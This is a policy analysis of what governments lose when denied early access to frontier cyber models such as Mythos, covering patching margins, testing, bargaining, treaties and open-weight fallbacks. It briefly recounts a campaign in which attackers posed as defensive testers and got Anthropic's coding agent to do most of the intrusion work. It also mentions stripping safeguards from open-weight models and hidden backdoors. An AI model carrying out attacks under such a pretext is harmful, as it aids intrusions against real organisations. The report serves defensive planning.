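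A defender with access from 7 April has 195 days to prepare. One who gets access on 1 July has 195 − 85 = 110 days, so the delay has used up 44% of the lead. If finding the flaws, writing the patches and installing them takes 90 days, the first defender finishes 105 days before the open-weight model arrives and the second only 20 days before. The general formula is:

margin = lag of open-weight models − delay in access − patching time

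The lag between open-weight models and the frontier is uncertain. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated it at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on 3 December, but he measured general ability rather than cyber skill.

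| Assumed lag | Lead left after an 85-day delay | Margin if patching takes 30 days | Margin if patching takes 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 days (general ability, December 2026) | 8 days | −22 days | −82 days |
| 122 days (four months) | 37 days | 7 days | −53 days |
| 195 days (six and a half months) | 110 days | 80 days | 20 days |
| 213 days (seven months) | 128 days | 98 days | 38 days |
| 304 days (ten months) | 219 days | 189 days | 129 days |

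A negative margin means that attackers can download an equally good model before the defender has finished patching. The late defender has up to 110 days to patch before the margin disappears if the lag is 195 days, but only 37 if it is four months. The same delay can therefore be a minor or a serious problem, and a government can't know which until the open-weight model arrives. AISI warned that its estimate didn't predict how soon open-weight models would match Mythos Preview's unusually large jump.

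The starting and end dates both make the EU's delay look shorter than it was. Many Glasswing partners had the model for weeks before 7 April, and nobody appears to have announced by early December that ENISA, the EU's cyber agency, had received Mythos. The 195 days from 7 April ran out on 19 October, so if ENISA never got the model, it had no lead left by then.

It is less clear whether an equivalent open-weight model had arrived. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* dates the finding of a six-to-seven-month lag to 16 October, and counting back gives a date between mid-March and mid-April. Mythos Preview came out in that window, so GLM-5.3 may have matched either Mythos Preview or only the best models released before it.

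By the same formula, a state loses less from a temporary cutoff than from never having access. The June export directive lasted 18 days, or 9% of a 195-day lead. Britain's interruption in the autumn lasted about six weeks, or roughly a fifth of that lead. These figures exclude the effort of planning for the next cutoff.

Both defenders could be worse off than these figures suggest, because an attacker might not have to wait. The attacker could get a closed model through a false account, or use a weaker model on published fixes, as in the Firefox test. But a government waiting for Mythos can still use the 85 days to search for flaws with the best models on general sale and to replace old equipment.

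### Judging the risk independently

Britain could test Mythos itself, but European regulators lacked technical details of the model. The Decoder pointed out in April that this limited their ability to assess the risks or decide which defences should come first.

But AISI published its main findings, so a German official could read them a week after Anthropic's announcement. For a general question such as how dangerous the model is, published results from a competent tester are a good substitute for access. Two testers can also check each other. AISI found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on short cyber tasks, and NIST reports that CAISI's evaluations also put its cyber skill at the level of Opus 4.6. On AISI's simulated networks, however, GLM-5.2 got only as far as the older Opus 4.5, although AISI considered this weaker evidence because it had fewer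 networks than tasks.

Published results are much less useful for questions about one country's own systems. AISI's simulated company network may look nothing like the software that runs the German railways. Governments that rely on AISI's reports also lose an independent source when AISI doesn't get access to a model, as happened in September when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from it.

### Regulating with less information

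In April the European Commission was studying how EU law, including the Cyber Resilience Act, applied to Mythos. The act sets security requirements for products with digital components. A regulator deciding how quickly manufacturers must fix flaws would benefit from knowing how quickly a model can exploit them. But it could get a reasonable idea from published tests, and nobody has identified a European rule that turned out badly because officials lacked access to Mythos.

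Access matters more when a regulator has to judge a particular company. If Anthropic says a safeguard works, the AI Office can check this properly only by attacking the safeguard. Without access, the office can still regulate AI, but it can check that developer's claims less thoroughly.

### Bargaining power

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that a government able to restore access selectively can demand something in return, such as limits on technology cooperation with China. They cite the United Arab Emirates, which accepted such terms in a partnership with the United States that also involved American chips and a planned five-gigawatt data-centre campus. The partnership shows that Washington attaches conditions to AI technology in general, but not that any country has had to make concessions to get a particular model. Britain regained testing access in October without any publicly known concession.

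A state without early access also finds it harder to gain bargaining power. An institute that never gets a model before release can't build a record of finding weaknesses, as AISI has, so it has less to offer the next time it asks for access.

### Losing a second set of testers

Without early access, a state's testers can't catch problems before release that others miss. Of the losses a state faces, this one has the best evidence, and other countries share it, including the developer's home state. When the British and American institutes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet together in 2024, the British challenges revealed progress in the model's hacking ability that the American ones did not. AISI also sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses in its safeguards. Fixing a safeguard benefits users everywhere, so a government that excludes a good foreign tester makes its own citizens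 a little less safe.

The benefit of a second tester depends on how much it differs from the first. An institute that runs the same public benchmark as CAISI will mostly get the same results, while one with private tests, unusual expertise or its own simulated network is more likely to find something new. A small state therefore has a better case for early access if it specialises, for example in port control systems, than if it copies what AISI already does.

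### The case for treating access as a strategic dependency

Woodward and Rogoyski, two computer scientists at the University of Surrey, combine several of these losses into an argument about national security. They argue that frontier models are becoming important in cyber conflict, and that the government of the country where a model is made can cut off foreign access to it within days. A contract with the developer doesn't prevent this, because the developer has to obey the law.

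Attackers, meanwhile, still have access to AI tools. The paper's main example is a campaign Anthropic detected in September 2025, in which a group it linked to the Chinese state used Anthropic's coding agent against about thirty organisations. The group told the model that the work was defensive testing, and the model then did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work. Attackers can also remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. A country could therefore lose the best tools for defence while still facing attackers who have tools nearly as good.

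Woodward and Rogoyski think most states can't afford to train their own frontier models. They recommend treating access like energy supply instead. A government should negotiate for continuity, keep a fallback it controls, and invest in people who can evaluate and run models. It should also put more effort into ordinary security.

They compare the situation with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe then paid for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. They expect AI controls to cause similar duplication, because no assurance from the controlling state is fully credible.

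### How well does the argument hold up?

They predicted in August that a government that has used such a power once will tend to use it again, and this came true in September, when the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from AISI. That was a request rather than an export control, and Washington reversed it in October. Sudden loss of access is a real danger, but each loss so far has been short.

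The claim that attackers will have better tools than defenders needs more support. If attackers rely on open-weight models, a government without access to closed ones can download the same models. It falls behind only if attackers get models as capable as the best closed ones, by using false accounts, stealing a model or building their own. The 2025 campaign shows that attackers can misuse a commercial model. But Anthropic restricted Mythos much more tightly, and the only public report that a group linked to China gained access to it rests on one source. Even with equal tools, an attacker may have the advantage because it has to find only one way in.

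Woodward and Rogoyski concede that basic failings still account for most successful intrusions. The attacks they reviewed exploited unpatched systems, default passwords and services left open to the internet. They think a government with a small budget would almost certainly get more protection today by spending money on fixing these than by spending the same amount on training models. This is good advice, but it also weakens the case for urgency, because a ministry that hasn't installed last year's updates would gain little from Mythos.

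However, some of the evidence behind this concession is now out of date. According to the paper, AI doesn't yet create a way in where basic security is sound. Three months later, GPT-6.2 Astra beat AISI's hardest simulated network in all twelve completed runs, even though AISI had not deliberately planted a way in. If real attackers get models like this, good basic security may no longer be enough, though it will still be necessary.

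Restricting a closed model gives those who have it an advantage of several months, which is why the excluded states mind. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argues that it hardly matters which governments get Mythos first, because it reads the Five Eyes warning as an admission that nobody can now keep powerful cyber skills away from malicious users. But when GLM-5.2 came out, CAISI judged it "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models" at cyberattacks.

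### Does wider sharing cause leaks?

Every additional recipient is another organisation that a spy could penetrate. Suppose, for illustration, that each recipient has an independent 1% chance per year of letting something important leak. With one recipient the annual risk of a leak is 1%, and adding a second almost doubles it to 1.99%. With 200 recipients, roughly the size of Glasswing after June, the risk is 86.6%, and adding one more raises it only to 86.7%.

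On these assumptions, secrecy is a good reason to keep the group small in the first days of testing, but a poor reason to exclude one well-protected government agency from a programme that already includes 200 organisations. The real chance of a leak will vary between organisations, and a careless agency could add more risk than a careful bank.

What could leak also matters. Testers who query a model on the developer's servers can't leak its weights, but they could leak their login details, transcripts or working exploits. A list of unpatched flaws is more dangerous to share, since anyone who steals it can use it without the model. A developer could reduce the danger by first telling allied agencies which product is affected and how urgent the problem is, and then giving them the exploit only if they need it to protect a system.

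### Which remedies can an outside state enforce?

An outside state can do some things without anyone's permission, but for others it depends on a developer or on the government that can overrule the developer.

| Remedy | What it could provide | Can the outside state enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiated access guarantees | Continued use or testing, with notice of any restriction | Only by retaliating |
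| Joint testing and shared results | Test results, and sometimes the model | No, because either partner can stop |
| Privileged access for allied defenders | Use of the model to find flaws | No, because the home government can withdraw it |
| Conditions on market access | Documents and testing | Yes, if the market is large and the developer sells the model there |
| Pooled regional institutes | Expertise and more weight in negotiations | It can build the institute but not compel access |
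| Open-weight models | Use and testing of a model some months behind | Yes, once it has the weights and the hardware |
| Domestic models | Full control | Yes, but the model will probably be much weaker |

### Promises from Washington and from developers

Woodward and Rogoyski want standing agreements like those governments already use for energy and defence supplies. Under them, the United States would publish its criteria for restricting a model, consult allies before restricting one, exempt them where possible and offer some remedy. Such an agreement would have helped in June, when allied governments lost access to Fable 5 without warning.

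A court is unlikely to hold Washington to such an agreement. The existing memoranda between the British and American institutes create no legal obligations, and an American president could probably cite national security to override a stronger agreement. An ally would therefore need a way to penalize the United States for breaking its promise. The paper mentions the Dutch company ASML, which leads the world in the machines used to make advanced chips. The Netherlands could in theory slow exports of these machines to the United States, but this would disrupt a supply of chips that Europe also needs, which is an extreme response to losing access to a model for 18 days.

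Developers could more easily keep a narrower promise to maintain a list of allied cyber agencies, infrastructure operators and emergency responders that retain access when everyone else loses it. The June directive showed that this is practical, since the Commerce Department restored Mythos 5 to roughly a hundred listed American organisations within two weeks. It could have added Germany's cyber agency to the list. But the department reserved the right to change the list at any time, so an ally added this way would have no guarantee of keeping access.

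The United States also has its own reasons to agree. American companies and armed forces use networks in allied countries, and an unpatched flaw in a foreign bank or port can harm them too. Allies may have more success pointing this out than asking for a guarantee they can't enforce.

### Using access to the market

The EU has the best enforceable way to get technical information, because its AI Act requires developers to give officials information about a model in order to sell it in Europe. The threat of a fine or a sales ban matters to a developer that earns a lot there. Norway or Kenya could pass the same law, but a developer might stop selling there rather than comply.

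The Commission might be able to measure much of what Mythos can do by demanding employee-level access to Fable, which Anthropic sells in Europe and which shares an underlying model with Mythos. Anthropic could dispute how far the Commission's power to demand access extends.

The threat of a European fine or sales ban is weakest when the developer's home government has forbidden sharing. It works better when the company itself is reluctant. If the American government forbade sharing, Anthropic would have to choose between paying a European fine and breaking American law, and would presumably pay the fine. Banning Fable from sale would also deprive European companies of a useful product.

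### Pooled institutes and the international network

Many countries could afford a good testing institute. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of evaluation and training skilled staff at tens of millions of dollars a year. Several small states could share that cost, and they would also avoid competing for the same few experts. A pooled institute would be more useful to developers than ten small ones, and a developer that refused it access would offend ten governments at once. But AISI lost its access in September despite its expertise.

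The institutes already have an international network. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists its members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. The members met in Seoul in July to compare evaluation tools and discuss the difficulties of testing AI agents. Around the same time, the network completed its first guidance on best practice.

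This work helps an outside state's testers avoid mistakes that others have already made, such as setting the token limit too low, and helps its officials better understand another country's results. However, the network shares methods, and membership doesn't give a country the right to access a model. In April, the EU and Canada were both members but had not tested Mythos, while Britain had. Members can at least practise together on open-weight models, since they don't need a developer's permission to use them. China, which makes several of the best open-weight models, isn't a member.

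Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed turning the network into a much stronger agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would share the benefits of AI with its members and monitor whether they regulated AI properly. Only countries with approved regulatory systems could import the most advanced chips. Belfield also suggested that the United States and its allies train frontier models together, which would make the allies part-owners instead of customers.

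The proposal gives countries a strong incentive to join, but control over advanced chips lies mainly with the United States and a few partners. Most outside states would therefore depend on the US government for chips, as they now do for models. Joint ownership would change their position more, but it would require the US government and leading US companies to give up an advantage. Belfield expected such institutions to take years or decades to build.

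### The Paris Call

On 22 September 2026, the Dutch government published a call from the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission for mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Governments have more influence together than alone, but the call didn't create any new rules.

Seven weeks later, President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The declaration stayed open to others, and the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026)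 also lists Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone.

The developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also promise to support testing by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and only in ways "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer that gives its model only to CAISI could reasonably claim to be keeping the promise on testing. The text doesn't specify a minimum testing period or give any signatory government a right to test.

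All signatories also agreed to publish the "non-sensitive" findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to build a shared public repository. This could help a country like Sierra Leone, which would otherwise have to collect results from many sources. It would help less with offensive capabilities, because the most useful findings about them are often the most sensitive. The signatories also recognise the value of sharing information about serious incidents quickly and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", but this does not commit them to creating a warning system.

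One commitment that needs no cooperation from developers is for governments to provide secure channels through which employees can report serious risks without fear of retaliation. American developers have staff in London, Paris and other foreign cities, and an employee there might tell a local official about a model that the company had left out of its reports. Secure channels can make such a tip more likely, though a government can't plan its defences around getting one.

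In *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the French group CeSIA thought the declaration was weak. The text sets no shared limits on risk. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, but the United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign. The missing US signature matters especially because the White House had interrupted Britain's access only two months earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI could sign in good faith and still delay a test if the US government asked them to.

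### Running an open-weight model at home

A government that has downloaded an open-weight model can use and test it as it likes, and no foreign company can switch it off. It is also cheaper to run. AISI paid about $85 for a long attempt at its simulated company network with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. It estimated that the same attempt would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese models. The cheapest model also did worst, but at that price a ministry could afford to search many more programs.

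An open-weight model may be enough for much defensive work, since sorting security alerts, reviewing code and deciding which patches to install first don't usually require the best model. It also gives a government a rough idea of what closed models could do some months earlier. But a government that relies on open-weight models alone won't learn of a sudden jump in frontier capabilities until attackers are about to get the same ability.

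The largest models need a lot of hardware. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for Kimi K3, and a government that rents these from an American cloud company becomes dependent on that company instead. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a domestic facility for sensitive government work would cost from tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. They also advise storing the weights locally and regularly practising the switch from a closed model. Without practice, the switch may fail when the next export directive takes effect.

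A government can keep the open-weight models it already has, but its supply of new ones is less secure. Most of the best open-weight models come from China, which could stop its companies publishing them. In July there were reports that the United States was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, and a group representing 179 founders and companies wrote to the White House and the Commerce Department to argue for continued access. American open-weight models are further behind. In December, Raschka put Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind the frontier in general ability, nearly twice the lag of China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. A foreign developer could also hide a backdoor in a model, which testers would struggle to find.

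### Building a domestic model

Training a model domestically would give a government the most control, but it is the hardest remedy to afford. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020 and will pass a billion dollars by 2027. At that rate, a national programme with a tenth of a leading company's budget can spend only what the leader spent nearly two years earlier. The programme would get more for that money than the leader did then, because algorithms have improved, but the leader also benefits from those improvements.

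A group of British companies is building an open-weight national model on the country's Isambard-AI supercomputer, which draws about 5 megawatts. A single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. The EU plans four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 processors each, compared with some 550,000 at the Colossus 2 site of the American company SpaceXAI. Europe would also have to import the processors, so the United States could still restrict the supply.

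A smaller and much more realistic goal is to adapt an existing open-weight model to the country's own language or to software that only its agencies use, which would cost a few million dollars. The adapted model wouldn't reproduce Mythos, but it could search systems that nobody else is likely to search. The government's engineers would also gain experience in running and testing models, which they could use as soon as they got access to a better one.
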